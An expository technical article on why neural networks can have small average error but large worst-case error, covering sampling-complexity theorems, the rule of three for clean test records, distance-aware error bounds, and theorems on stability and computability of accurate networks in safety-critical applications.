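# Limits of neural networks on complex input-output relationships in safety-critical tasks

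## What average error and worst-case error measure

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable coefficients, called weights. Engineers use one to reproduce a relation between inputs and outputs that they cannot write as a convenient formula, or to imitate an exact calculation that is too slow for the job. A network that imitates such a calculation is called a surrogate. The relation a network is meant to reproduce is called the target function. In a face-recognition lock, the target function maps a camera image to a yes or no, and in a drug pump, it maps a patient's measurements to a dose.

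Neural networks now perform tasks in cars, aircraft, hospitals and power grids, where a wrong output can injure people. Some of these tasks involve complex input-output relationships, which a network can match closely on almost every input yet get badly wrong on a few. The standard scores are averages, so a few large errors barely change them. Researchers therefore distinguish a network's average error from its worst-case error, which is the largest error it makes on any input and is much harder to establish.

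### Fitting a network to examples

Training starts from a set of examples, each an input paired with its correct output. A loss function measures the gap between the network's output and the correct one, for example as the squared difference. The training algorithm takes a few examples at a time, computes how the loss on them would change if each weight moved slightly, and shifts every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Many thousands of these steps reduce the mean loss over the examples. Berner and Grohs, in *Robustness and Accuracy of Deep Learning Algorithms*, point out that the usual measure of success after training is also an expected loss, and that it depends heavily on the distribution of the data. Engineers estimate it on a test set, made up of examples they kept out of training.

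*Minimizing the Maximal Loss* (Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler, 2016) gives three reasons for minimizing the mean loss rather than the largest loss. First, the mean takes less compute to minimize, because the gradient on one randomly chosen example is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the mean, and the maximum has no such shortcut. Second, extra accuracy on the training examples may not carry over to new ones. Third, a single mislabelled example can ruin a fit that minimizes the maximum, because the algorithm will change the entire function to fit that example.

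The last reason is serious wherever labels come from people or noisy sensors. *Learning with Average Top-k Loss* (2017) proposes a compromise, the mean of the *k* largest losses. On its synthetic datasets, outliers distort the maximum, while minimizing the average can sacrifice correct classifications near the boundary between classes, especially when the classes are unequal in size. The objection mostly doesn't apply to a surrogate, because the exact calculation supplies its labels and a large loss is therefore a real error.

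### Three measures of error

Write $f$ for the target function, $\hat f$ for the network, $\mathcal X$ for the domain (the set of inputs under consideration) and $P$ for the probability distribution from which inputs come. The average error is the expected size of the miss:

$$E_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\,|f(x) - \hat f(x)|$$

The worst-case error is the supremum over the domain, meaning the largest miss on any input, however rare:

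$$E_{\text{worst}} = \sup_{x \in \mathcal X} |f(x) - \hat f(x)|$$

Nobody can try every input in a continuous domain, so what a tester usually has is the sampled maximum, the largest miss among $n$ inputs actually tried:

$$E_{\text{samp}} = \max_{i=1,\dots,n} |f(x_i) - \hat f(x_i)|$$

The average error of a fixed network changes when $P$ changes, but its worst-case error depends only on the domain. The worst-case error is never smaller than the average error or the sampled maximum, so if it is small, the other two are also small. Small values of those two don't guarantee a small worst-case error. Bemporad (2026) stresses this in *Worst-case Nonlinear Regression with Error Bounds* for control engineering, where designers need an upper bound on the error to prove that a controlled machine stays stable. For a classifier, whose output is either right or wrong, a single wrong input raises the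 worst-case error to its maximum, so it is more useful to ask whether a stated region contains such an input.

Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU Networks to High Uniform Accuracy Is Intractable*, whose main theorem concerns how many samples it takes to rule out large misses, illustrate the gap with a function of a single input:

$$f(x) = \log(\sin(50x) + 2) + \sin(5x)$$

The target function is a slow wave with a fast ripple on top. The network, 22 layers deep and 50 units wide, trained on 1,000 uniformly distributed points, with 5,000 passes over the data. The interval has length one and holds about eight ripples, so each ripple had roughly 125 examples, which is ample. The network's average error was 0.0028 and its maximum error was 0.19, about 68 times as large. The large errors must be confined to narrow stretches. Errors of 0.095 or more, half the maximum, can cover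 at most about 3 per cent of the interval, because a wider stretch would by itself push the average above 0.0028.

The figure of 0.19 is the largest error found at $2^{24}$ random test points, or nearly 17 million. On a line of length one, those points lie so close together that the true worst case is probably not much higher. With more inputs, the same number of points quickly becomes sparse. A regular grid of $2^{24}$ points has 256 values per input for three inputs, four for twelve inputs, and two for 24.

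A sampled maximum can become a guarantee with the help of a Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in input that caused it. If the error has Lipschitz constant $K$, and every input in the domain lies within distance $h$ of a tested one, then

$$E_{\text{worst}} \le E_{\text{samp}} + K h$$

Bemporad uses this reasoning to show that a long enough search comes within any chosen tolerance of the true maximum. His training method tries to reduce the maximum error directly. It fits the network to minimise the largest error on the current examples, searches the domain for the input with the largest error, and adds that input and its correct output to the examples. It repeats these steps until the error drops below a threshold or it reaches a computing limit. The method requires that $f$ can be evaluated at any input, which is realistic for a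 surrogate but impossible for a diagnosis that only a biopsy can settle.

When the target function can't be computed, defining the worst-case error requires an assumption about what that function could be. *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (2025) defines the worst-case error at a given input as the largest deviation over all admissible target functions that agree with the data to within a tolerance. The resulting bound is only as good as the choice of admissible functions.

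### What makes a relationship complex

"Highly complex" is a loose term, but here it refers to properties that make large local errors likely or hard to find. The most obvious of these properties is fast variation. The target in the example above has a maximum slope of about 34, so changing the input by 0.01 can change the output by about a third. A network that places a ripple slightly to one side therefore has a large error.

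A network can have a low average error but a large worst-case error when the target output changes abruptly, as it does in many safety rules. For example, a valve opens at a set pressure, or a collision-avoidance system changes its advice from climb to descend. The most common kind of network, the ReLU network, has units that output the larger of zero and a weighted sum of their inputs, so its output is continuous and cannot jump. If the target jumps from 0 to 1 at some point, the network has to pass through the values between, and its worst-case error near the jump is at least one half. Adding units can confine that error to a thinner strip and bring the average error arbitrarily close to zero, but it cannot bring the worst-case error below one half.

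Regions of large error are hard to find when inputs interact. Ten inputs with ten settings each take 100 tests if their effects add up, because a tester can vary one input at a time. If each input's effect depends on all the others, there are ten billion combinations to test.

The target can also follow different rules in rare regimes. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler model the data as a mixture in which a share $\lambda$ comes from a "rare" distribution and the rest from a "typical" one. A network that is right on every typical input and wrong on every rare one has an overall error rate of $\lambda$, so if $\lambda$ is one in a thousand, the network is 99.9 per cent accurate. In their example, a face detector trained with ordinary pictures without faces as negative examples learns to look for an oval with something like eyes in it, so it mistakes a watermelon for a face.

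They also tested a remedy, an algorithm that trains more often on the examples the network still gets wrong. On photographs of faces it reached zero training error within 30 passes, and its test error was 0.14 per cent, against 0.35 per cent for ordinary training after 14,000 passes. The comparison favours the algorithm, though, because the researchers had first discarded every picture that an ordinarily trained network misclassified, which removed the outliers that make this kind of training risky. The test score was also an average again, with no separate figure for the rare pictures.

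### Why danger changes the choice of measure

In safety-critical tasks, it is not safe to assume that all errors are equally harmful or that future inputs will resemble the test set. If both were true, average error would be the right thing to minimise.

Suppose two networks each set 100,000 doses for a hospital's drug pumps. Network A makes 2,000 errors, all small ones that a nurse corrects. Network B makes only 200 errors, but five are tenfold overdoses and the other 195 are small. If a small error counts as one unit of harm and an overdose as 1,000, network A does 2,000 units of harm and network B does 195 + 5,000 = 5,195. Network B does more than twice as much harm with a tenth as many errors. It does more harm than network A whenever an overdose counts as more than 361 small errors.

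If each error is weighted by its severity, A comes out better on average expected harm, without any need for a worst-case measure, but this comparison requires knowing how often the overdoses happen. Here the rate is one in 20,000, so a test of 10,000 doses has a 61 per cent chance of containing no overdose. In that case, B looks better on every measure, weighted or not.

Severity also varies with the setting. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, gives the example of a robot that spills water, which is a nuisance in a laboratory but a hazard in the home of a person who needs assistance. The report also contrasts one bad driver with a fleet of autonomous vehicles that all choose the same unsafe action because their software shares a fault. Human drivers differ, so their mistakes are scattered, but copies of one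 network make the same mistakes in the same conditions. If the network handles a certain kind of fog badly, a single fog bank can cause every car that enters it to fail. Two fleets with equal average error can therefore differ greatly in how much harm they cause on their worst day.

The data a network sees in use can also differ from its training data. Berner and colleagues name this distribution shift, along with security checks such as facial authentication, as cases that call for uniform accuracy, a guarantee on every input. A change of season or hospital can make a rare input common. An attacker can do this deliberately. Someone who has found one face image that opens the lock can present it every time, however improbable it is under $P$.

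Worst-case error is not always the right target, because it depends on which inputs the designer includes in the domain. If the domain includes inputs that can never occur, any network can look unsafe. Participants at the workshop behind *Science of Safe AI* worried that exaggerated worst cases could produce systems so cautious that they are less safe. For example, a car that brakes hard for every shadow is more likely to be hit from behind.

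### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a network passes $n$ independent tests without a failure. Its failure rate $p$ need not be zero, and a short calculation, which Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, sets out for general readers, shows how large it could still be. The chance of passing one test is $1-p$, and the chance of passing all $n$ is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

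$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, and so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The rule of three states that if a system passes $n$ independent tests without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about $3/n$. At $n=100$ the rule gives 3 per cent, while the exact bound is 2.95 per cent. If the true rate were above the bound, 100 tests without a failure would occur less than one time in twenty.

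Medicine has long relied on the rule. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons who might call a technique safe because nothing has gone wrong yet. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent for X-rays that caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The upper bound on the risk is 3/167, or 1.8 per cent, which is twelve times the known risk of the old agent. Very rare failures require far more data. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND study, used the same formula to find that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, a fatality rate no worse than that of American drivers (1.09 per 100 million miles).

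Winkler and colleagues warn against treating the rule-of-three bound as an estimate. The newborn daughter of one of them was the first to test positive in a screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. When they used the bound as the false-positive rate, her chance of having the disorder came out at 1.8 per cent. When they used their own best estimate, which drew on expert knowledge of the test, it was 5.3 per cent. The bound was meant to be cautious, but it made the disorder seem about a third as likely. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on the System Safety mailing list, similarly objects that the RAND calculation starts from no knowledge of the car except its mileage. It proposes asking instead how much the driving adds to the confidence already justified by careful design.

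Prior evidence can tighten the bound, but the bound still applies only to the distribution that produced the tests. According to the post, even the simple calculation assumes the best possible conditions, in which nothing changes and all the evidence stays relevant. A software update or a new city breaks that assumption. Within a single test campaign, the rule also applies to each group separately, with $n$ as the size of the group. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains this for age and sex groups in drug trials. If 3,000 clean test drives include 30 in fog, the bound is 0.1 per cent for the whole mix of drives and about 10 per cent for fog. Both bounds limit only the frequency of failures, not their severity.

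## Theorems on how many samples uniform accuracy requires

The rule of three applies to a network that is already trained. A harder problem is how many training examples a method needs to guarantee a small error on every input. Mathematicians have proved that this number can grow exponentially with the number of input variables, even when a small network could reproduce the target function exactly.

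### A suitable network exists

The usual reason for expecting a neural network to cope with a complex target is the universal approximation theorem, which Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025), in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*, trace to George Cybenko and to Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White. In its standard form, it states that for any continuous function $f$ on a closed, bounded domain $\mathcal X$, and any tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a network $\hat f$ with

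$$\sup_{x \in \mathcal X} |f(x) - \hat f(x)| \le \varepsilon$$

This is a statement about worst-case error, so it can sound like a safety guarantee. It is easy to see why it holds for ReLU networks with one input. The graph of such a network is a chain of straight segments, and someone who knows $f$ can place the joints on the graph of $f$, close enough together that every segment stays within $\varepsilon$ of it.

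However, that construction uses complete knowledge of $f$. In training, the method has only examples and must return a network close to whichever function produced them. The theorem doesn't give the number of examples this takes or a procedure for finding the weights. It also doesn't cover discontinuous functions.

### How a bump hides between samples

Suppose all we know about a target on the interval from 0 to 1 is that its slope is never steeper than $K$. A method asks for the value of $f$ at $m$ points, and every answer is zero. The points leave at most $m+1$ gaps with a total length of 1, so at least one gap is $1/(m+1)$ long or longer. A triangular bump with sides of slope $K$ fits into that gap and reaches a height of

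$$h = \frac{K}{2(m+1)}$$

The flat function, the bump and the same bump upside down all produce the same $m$ zeros, so the method returns the same output for all three. The two bumps are $2h$ apart at the peak, so the output must differ from at least one of them by $h$ or more there. More computing power or a better training algorithm would not help, because the data are identical for all three functions.

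The hidden function is also a very small network. Three ReLU units are enough to produce a bump with centre $y$ and half-width $r$:

$$K\left[\rho(x-y+r) - 2\rho(x-y) + \rho(x-y-r)\right], \qquad \rho(t) = \max(0,t)$$

With $K = 10$ and 999 evenly spaced samples, the bump is 0.001 wide and 0.005 high. A method that returns the flat function has a worst-case error of 0.005. Its average error over uniformly distributed inputs is the area of the bump, 0.0000025, which is 2,000 times smaller.

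In one dimension, a simple method comes close to this limit. It divides the interval into $m$ equal cells, samples the middle of each, and uses that value across the whole cell. No input is more than $1/(2m)$ from a sample, so the error is at most $K/(2m)$. With $K = 10$, 1,000 samples guarantee an error of at most 0.005, and no method can guarantee less than 0.004995 with that many samples.

The number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Dividing each side of a $d$-dimensional cube into $k$ parts gives $k^d$ cells. With fewer than $k^d$ samples, at least one cell is empty and can contain a bump whose height is proportional to $K/k$. Halving the error therefore requires doubling $k$, which multiplies the number of samples by $2^d$. This factor is 2 for one input and 1,024 for ten.

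### The theorem and its numbers

Berner and colleagues made this argument precise for networks. They consider targets with $d$ inputs, each between 0 and 1, and assume that the class of possible targets includes every ReLU network with $L$ layers (counting the output layer), at most $3d$ units per layer, and weights no larger than $c$ in size. A method may query the target at any $m$ points and gets exact answers. If it guarantees an error of at most $\varepsilon$ for every target in the class, then

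$$m \ge \left(\frac{c^L (3d)^{L-1}}{1536\, d\, \varepsilon}\right)^d$$

The proof builds the bump layer by layer. The first layer makes a one-dimensional peak for each input. The second adds the peaks and subtracts a threshold, leaving a positive result only where all the inputs are close to the centre, and the ReLU sets the result to zero everywhere else. Each further layer multiplies the height by up to $3dc$, so deeper networks can produce taller bumps. The theorem requires at least three layers because, with two or more inputs, a shallower ReLU network cannot produce a bump that is zero outside a small box.

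For an error of 1/1024 the bound simplifies to

$$m \ge 2^d \cdot c^{dL} \cdot (3d)^{d(L-2)}$$

With $c = 1$ and $L = 3$, this is $(6d)^d$:

| Inputs | Weights in a target network of full width | Samples required, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67 | 144 |
| 3 | 136 | 5,832 |
| 5 | 346 | about 24 million |
| 10 | 1,291 | about 6 × 10¹⁷ |

The ten-input target has only 1,291 weights, but collecting the samples would take about 19,000 years at a million evaluations per second. A fourth layer would multiply the number of samples required by another $30^{10}$, or about $6 \times 10^{14}$. Berner and colleagues give the example of 15 inputs, seven layers and weights up to 2, for which the number of samples required exceeds the estimated number of atoms in the universe.

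These figures depend heavily on the tolerance, and 1/1024 is stricter than it looks. If every weight in the ten-input network equals 1, its output can reach 9,931, so an error of 1/1024 is about one ten-millionth of that. For the same class of networks, the formula requires only 5 samples at a tolerance of 0.05 and about 48 million at 0.01. Above a tolerance of about 0.059, it requires less than one sample, which is no restriction. The number of samples required rises quickly once the tolerance is small compared with the height of the bumps that the class allows, so the theorem doesn't make every ten-input problem infeasible.

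Limits on the weights also have a large effect. Many training methods penalise the sum of the squared weights. If the square root of that sum is at most $c$ in each layer, the quantity in brackets becomes $c^L/(768\,d\,\varepsilon)$. For an error of 1/1024, the bound is below one sample with $c = 1$ and two or more inputs, but about two trillion samples with $c = 2$, seven layers and ten inputs. A penalty on the weights can therefore make the exponential growth start only at smaller errors, but the exponent is still $d$.

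Berner and colleagues also prove an upper bound, using the same cell-by-cell method as in one dimension. Limits on the weights give every network in the class a known maximum Lipschitz constant, so a fine enough grid is sufficient. For networks of width $B$ with weights up to $c$, the grid needs at most

$$m \le \left(\frac{d\, c^L B^{L-1}}{\varepsilon}\right)^d$$

samples. With $B = 3d$, this depends on $\varepsilon$, $c$ and $L$ in the same way as the lower bound, but the factors that depend on $d$ are far apart. For the two-input case in the table, 144 samples are necessary and about 5.4 billion are sufficient. The true requirement is somewhere between them, and the researchers conjecture that neither bound is the best possible.

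### Why average error is cheaper

A small average error requires far fewer samples, because a bump that fills one cell out of $k^d$ barely changes the average. In standard learning theory, the number of samples needed for a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$ is at most proportional to $D/\varepsilon^2$, where $D$ is the pseudodimension, a measure of how flexible the class of functions is. For ReLU networks, $D$ grows a little faster than the number of weights times the number of layers. When the number of inputs rises from two to ten, the number of weights in the table grows about 19-fold, and the minimum number of samples for uniform accuracy grows by a factor of about $4 \times 10^{15}$. The result for average error covers only the number of samples, and finding the best-fitting network can still take an impractical amount of computing time.

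Bumps like those in the proof also appeared in experiments. Berner and colleagues generated 40 "teacher" networks with random weights and trained "student" networks to copy them, in 8,640 runs with one or three inputs and 100 to 100,000 samples. The students' maximum error was clearly larger than their average error, and with one input the maximum error seemed to stop falling as samples were added. On the hardest teacher for 100 samples, the best training settings gave a maximum error of 0.0027 and an average error of 0.00024. The larger maximum error came from narrow spikes in the teacher that fell between the samples. Because the runs used at most three inputs, they could not test the exponential growth that makes the theorem discouraging.

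### The theory-to-practice gap

Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021) show in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning* that a function can be hard to learn even if small networks can approximate it very well. They group functions by a rate $\alpha$. A function belongs to the group for $\alpha$ if, for every $n$, some network with at most $n$ nonzero weights is within $n^{-\alpha}$ of it on every input. With $\alpha = 4$, ten times as many weights reduce the error bound by a factor of 10,000.

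If it took about $n$ samples to find $n$ weights, the error would fall equally fast with the number of samples, $N$. Grohs and Voigtlaender prove that the best guaranteed worst-case error falls like $N^{-\beta}$ instead. When the sizes of the weights stay roughly bounded and networks have at most $\ell$ layers, with $\ell$ at least three,

$$\beta = \frac{1}{d} \cdot \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \lfloor \ell/2 \rfloor}$$

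where the brackets mean rounding down. However large $\alpha$ is, $\beta$ is never more than $1/d$. Take ten inputs, three layers and $\alpha = 4$, so that $\beta = 0.08$. To reduce the error tenfold, a network needs 1.8 times as many weights, but the training method needs about three trillion times as many samples. If there is no limit on the number of layers, $\beta$ is zero, and no power of $N$ describes a guaranteed rate of improvement.

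Ben Adcock and Nick Dexter had already coined the term "theory-to-practice gap" for a shortfall they found in experiments. Polynomial approximation has no such gap. For functions with smoothness $\alpha$, sample-based methods achieve the rate $\alpha/d$, so smoother targets are easier to learn, with no upper limit on the rate.

Grohs and Voigtlaender conclude that deep learning is unsuitable where high uniform accuracy is needed and the only thing known about the target is that networks approximate it well. Their bound covers every method that works from samples, so an older numerical method would do no better on the same class of targets. The older method has an advantage only if its own assumption about the target, such as smoothness, is true.

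The 2025 paper by Grohs and colleagues extends the result to errors between the average and the maximum. It uses the $L^p$ error, which is the mean of the $p$-th power of the error, raised to the power $1/p$. This is the average error for $p = 1$ and the root-mean-square error for $p = 2$, and it approaches the maximum as $p$ grows. Under similar conditions on the weights, they find that

$$\beta \le \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{d} \cdot \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \lfloor \ell/2 \rfloor}$$

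For the root-mean-square error, the earlier work ruled out only rates above 3/2. The new limit is below $1/2 + 1/d$, which is 0.51 with 100 inputs. A rate of 1/2 means that halving the error takes four times as many samples, as in Monte Carlo estimation, which estimates an average from random draws.

Their proof places a single bump at random. Cubes with sides of $\tfrac12 N^{-1/d}$ around each of the $N$ samples together cover a volume of at most $2^{-d}$, so a random location is outside all of them with a probability of at least one half, regardless of how many samples there are or where they lie. With ten inputs, the probability is at least 99.9 per cent.

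The same paper covers neural operators, which are networks whose input is an entire function. For example, a surrogate might take the temperature at every point of an engine part and predict how it will change. Because such an input can vary in infinitely many independent directions, the $1/d$ term disappears. For two common designs, DeepONets and Fourier neural operators, the best guaranteed rate is at most $1/p$, and for uniform error it is zero. The proof assumes that the inputs vary in infinitely many directions. If engineers only ever adjust the same five settings of a simulator, the problem has five inputs and the limits for finite $d$ apply.

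### What the bounds cover and what avoids them

All these results are about the worst case, meaning that every method does badly on at least one target in the class. Berner and colleagues leave open whether typical targets are equally hard. Their proof uses enough cells that at least half contain no sample points, so a method also does badly on average over the possible positions of the bump, which is why choosing sample points at random does not help. However, each hard target in the proof is a single bump on a known background, and the theorem does not estimate how often a dosing rule or a flight controller has that form.

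Choosing each new sample based on earlier results doesn't help either. Until a sample lands on the bump, every result is zero, so the method picks the same points it would for a flat function. Bemporad's training method, which keeps adding the worst input it finds, is adaptive in this sense. It may work well on a particular surrogate, but on the hardest targets it needs as many evaluations as any other method. Measuring derivatives instead of values doesn't help, because the bump's derivatives are also zero outside its cell. Berner and colleagues point out that their bound therefore extends to physics-informed networks, which train on a differential equation at sample points.

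Knowing that the function cannot have an isolated bump reduces the number of samples needed. Two polynomials in one variable of degree less than $m$ that agree at $m$ distinct points are identical, so $m$ exact samples determine such a polynomial. A polynomial of degree three in ten variables has 286 coefficients, and 286 well-placed exact samples determine it. If the polynomial is sparse, meaning that most of its coefficients are zero, techniques from compressed sensing can recover it from fewer samples than it has coefficients.

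Other kinds of structure work similarly. If the effects of the inputs add up, a bump in one input becomes a ridge across the whole domain, so it shows up in samples far from the peak. A narrow target network also makes the problem easier. In the general version of the theorem, the exponent is the smaller of the number of inputs and a third of the network's width, rounded down. A target with 100 inputs but only 30 units per layer therefore has an exponent of 10.

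Using this knowledge usually means changing the training method. Berner and colleagues describe fitting a polynomial to the data first and then writing it as a network, which fixes most of the weights in advance. In ordinary deep learning, the data determine all the weights. Their assumption that nothing else is known fits some cases well, such as when someone copies another company's network by querying it and knows little beyond a likely architecture. But an engineer compressing a network can read its weights, and the theorem does not limit methods that use them. The proof applies only to ReLU networks, and the researchers leave convolutional networks and transformers for future work.

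### Error bounds that grow with distance from the data

A known Lipschitz constant is a weaker kind of knowledge, since it limits how tall a bump can be without ruling it out. It does make it possible to calculate a separate error bound for each input. Let $\tau$ be the training input nearest to $x$, and suppose that the target and the network both have a Lipschitz constant of at most $K$. Going from $x$ to $\tau$ and back gives

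$$|f(x) - \hat f(x)| \le |f(x) - f(\tau)| + |f(\tau) - \hat f(\tau)| + |\hat f(\tau) - \hat f(x)| \le 2K\|x - \tau\| + \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the largest error at a training input. If the network matches the recorded outputs exactly, $\delta$ is just the largest error in the recordings. *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* uses this as its basic bound. With $K = 10$ and $\delta = 0.05$, an input at a distance of 0.02 from the data has an error of at most 0.45, and one at a distance of 0.2 has an error of at most 4.05.

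The paper then tries to tighten the bound with a network that ends in splines, which are curves made of polynomial pieces that meet at chosen training inputs called knots. If the fit is exact at the knots, a classical formula limits the error between them, and the method adds any error it finds at the knots. To control the slope of the earlier layers, the training algorithm scales down a layer's weights whenever the layer could stretch distances by more than a set factor. In a test on $10\cos x$, leaving out this step hardly changed the mean squared error but raised the average error bound from about 10 to about 2,400.

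A valid bound can therefore be too loose to use. In another test, each method had 1,000 samples of $\cos x$, and all the neural networks had about 200 parameters. The spline network's bound held at every test point, but it averaged 2.07, which is more than the difference between the function's highest and lowest values. A Gaussian process, which gives a range of probable values for each output, had an average bound of 0.02, but the true value was outside its range at 36 per cent of the test points. Neither bound is much use in a safety argument, although the loose one is at least not misleadingly precise.

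Distance-awareness does not avoid the limits set by the sampling theorems either. With ten inputs and a million samples, at least 99.9 per cent of the domain differs from every sample by more than 0.063 in at least one coordinate. If $K = 10$, the basic bound exceeds 1.25 throughout that region. The bound can still identify the inputs for which the data support a prediction, so that a controller can slow down or hand over control when it encounters other inputs. The method cannot cover a target function that jumps, because such a function has no finite Lipschitz constant.

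The most serious weakness is that the guarantee requires $K$ to be a true upper limit, but the paper's experiments estimate it from the training data. The researchers tested the effect of deliberately setting $K$ too low, using $10\cos x$ with added noise. With the full estimate, 1.5 per cent of test points violated the bound, which they attribute to the noise. With half the estimate, 6.6 per cent did, and with a tenth, 44.5 per cent. The root-mean-square error was about 0.58 in every case, so an engineer who monitored only the average error would not have noticed that the bound had failed.

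If the training data leave out a bump in the function, an estimate of $K$ from those data can be too low. In a further test, the researchers removed all training inputs between −3 and 3 from targets with a bump 10 units high at zero. In the simplest version, where the bump is the whole function, the steepest slope is about 3.0 inside the gap but only about 2.4 outside it, so an estimate from the remaining data would be at least a fifth too low. If the bump were narrow enough to fit entirely inside the gap, the remaining data would be flat and the estimate of $K$ would be zero. For a network that fitted those data exactly, the calculated error bound would also be zero, even at the top of the bump. A value of $K$ that supports a safety claim has to come from outside the data, for example from the physical limit on how fast a valve or a temperature can change.

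## Theorems and tests on stability and computability

The sampling theorems concern targets that cannot be distinguished using the examples. A second group covers problems for which an accurate and stable network exists, but either training produces an unstable one or no algorithm can compute such a network. A network is stable if its output barely changes when a small change to the input leaves the correct output the same. With an unstable network, a slight movement by a patient could turn a correct scan into a misleading one.

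### How an accurate network can rely on a fragile clue

In *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2025) prove that for many simple two-class classification problems, every ReLU network of a size fixed in advance is either inaccurate or unstable once there are enough data. For the same problems, a larger network exists that is both accurate and stable.

Their proof uses a target with a striped pattern. Only the first input, $x_1$, affects the correct label, which is 0 between 1/2 and 1, 1 between 1/3 and 1/2, 0 between 1/4 and 1/3, and so on, in ever thinner stripes. Each data point lies well inside a stripe. The second input, $x_2$, has no effect on the correct label, but in the data it happens to be 0 whenever the label is 0 and a tiny number $\delta$ whenever the label is 1:

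| Point | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.400 | $\delta$ | 1 |
| 3 | 0.286 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.222 | $\delta$ | 1 |

A network with one hidden unit can ignore $x_1$ and output $x_2/\delta$. It correctly labels every training point and every new point from the same source, so its test score is perfect. But if $x_2$ drops by $\delta$ at point 2, the network outputs 0, although the correct label is still 1.

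Other networks of a similar size do little better. Suppose there are 100 such points, $\delta = 0.00001$, and a network with one hidden layer of ten units classifies every point correctly. Along the line $x_2 = 0$, each unit switches on or off at most once, so the output consists of at most 11 straight pieces. Each piece crosses 0.5 at most once, so the predicted labels along the line form at most 12 alternating runs of 0 and 1, of which at most six are runs of 1. The 50 points labelled 0 lie on this line and separate the stripes labelled 1, so each run of 1 can reach only one of those stripes. The network is therefore wrong on the line in at least 44 of the 50 stripes labelled 1. Lowering $x_2$ by 0.00001 changes the predicted label at 44 or more points, and the same shift works for all of them.

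A stable network uses $x_1$ instead. The construction of Bastounis and colleagues uses four hidden units for each stripe labelled 1, or 200 units for these 100 points. Changes in $x_2$ don't affect it, and it can tolerate shifts of 0.00004 in $x_1$, four times the shift that makes the small network fail. Larger data sets include points in thinner stripes, so the stable network has to grow with the data.

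Bastounis and colleagues conclude that no training method with a fixed network size can solve the problem. The theorem covers every network of that size, regardless of how its weights were found, so the conclusion also applies to adversarial training, which trains on the worst input near each example. More data make the problem worse, because a network of fixed size then has more stripes to misclassify.

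The theorem applies only to very large datasets, though. The number of training and validation examples must be at least a constant times $[(N_1+1)(N_2+1)\cdots]^{3/2}$, where $N_1, N_2, \dots$ are the widths of the hidden layers. Under the conditions in the proof, the constant is about 4 million. A network with ten hidden units then needs about 144 million examples before the theorem guarantees even one unstable point. A network with three hidden layers of 100 units each, which is small by current standards, needs about four quadrillion. In the ten-unit case, the proof also guarantees the stable network's answers only for shifts smaller than about $10^{-59}$.

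These constants are very loose, as the 100-point example shows, but the theorem as stated implies almost nothing about large networks trained on ordinary amounts of data. The mechanism is more relevant to practice. When a robust clue and a fragile one both predict the labels, training for accuracy alone does not favor the robust one, and a test set from the same source cannot show which one the network uses.

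### Networks that exist but that no algorithm can compute

The mathematician Steve Smale ended his list of 18 problems for the 21st century with a question that *What do AI algorithms actually learn?* (2019) words as "What are the limits of intelligence, both artificial and human?" Anders Hansen and his co-authors present several of their theorems as partial answers. They follow Smale's advice to study computers that work with approximate numbers, since a digital computer rounds even 1/3. In their model, an algorithm can obtain any number in its data to any finite number of digits, but never the exact value.

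A small example shows how this can make a problem unsolvable. Suppose a device takes one measurement of two unknowns, and the task is to minimise

$$|x_1| + |x_2| \quad \text{subject to} \quad a_1x_1 + a_2x_2 = 0.002$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are very close to 1. Minimising the sum of absolute values is a standard way to find a solution with few nonzero entries. If $a_1$ is slightly larger than $a_2$, the answer is very nearly (0.002, 0). If $a_2$ is slightly larger, it is very nearly (0, 0.002). If they are equal, the two answers are equally good, and so is any mixture of them.

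In the tied case, an algorithm has to answer after reading a finite number of digits, so it gives the same answer whenever $a_1$ and $a_2$ differ only in later digits. The two correct answers are 0.0028 apart, so no single output is within 0.001 of both, and the algorithm fails in at least one direction. Choosing at random can't succeed more than half the time in both directions. An accuracy of 0.01 is easy because the midpoint (0.001, 0.001) is only 0.0014 from either answer. For each exact pair of coefficients, some network gives the right answer, and it could even be a constant, but the difficulty is finding out which network to use.

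*The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks* (Colbrook, Antun and Hansen, 2022) extends this kind of limit to networks that reconstruct a signal from fewer measurements than unknowns. For every whole number $K$ of at least 3, the paper constructs a class of problems with three levels of difficulty, depending on the accuracy required. With $K = 6$, no training algorithm can guarantee an error of at most $10^{-6}$, and a randomised one cannot achieve it with a probability above one half. An algorithm can reach $10^{-5}$, but it may need an arbitrarily large amount of training data. For $10^{-4}$, one training example is enough. The problems are well conditioned, so the usual measures of numerical sensitivity do not reveal these limits.

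*Stable and Accurate Neural Networks*, a set of lecture slides by Colbrook, reports an experiment with 19 measurements of 20 unknowns and 8,000 training samples. The experiment compares LISTA, a network that learns the steps of a standard sparse-recovery algorithm, with a FIRENET, a design by Colbrook and his co-authors. For versions of the problem with $K$ = 1, 3 and 6, LISTA's errors were about 0.3, 0.003 and 0.000003, and the FIRENET's were about 0.26, 0.0026 and 0.0000015. Every error was between $10^{-K}$ and $10^{-(K-1)}$, as the theorem predicts. Supplying the data to 30 binary digits instead of ten made almost no difference.

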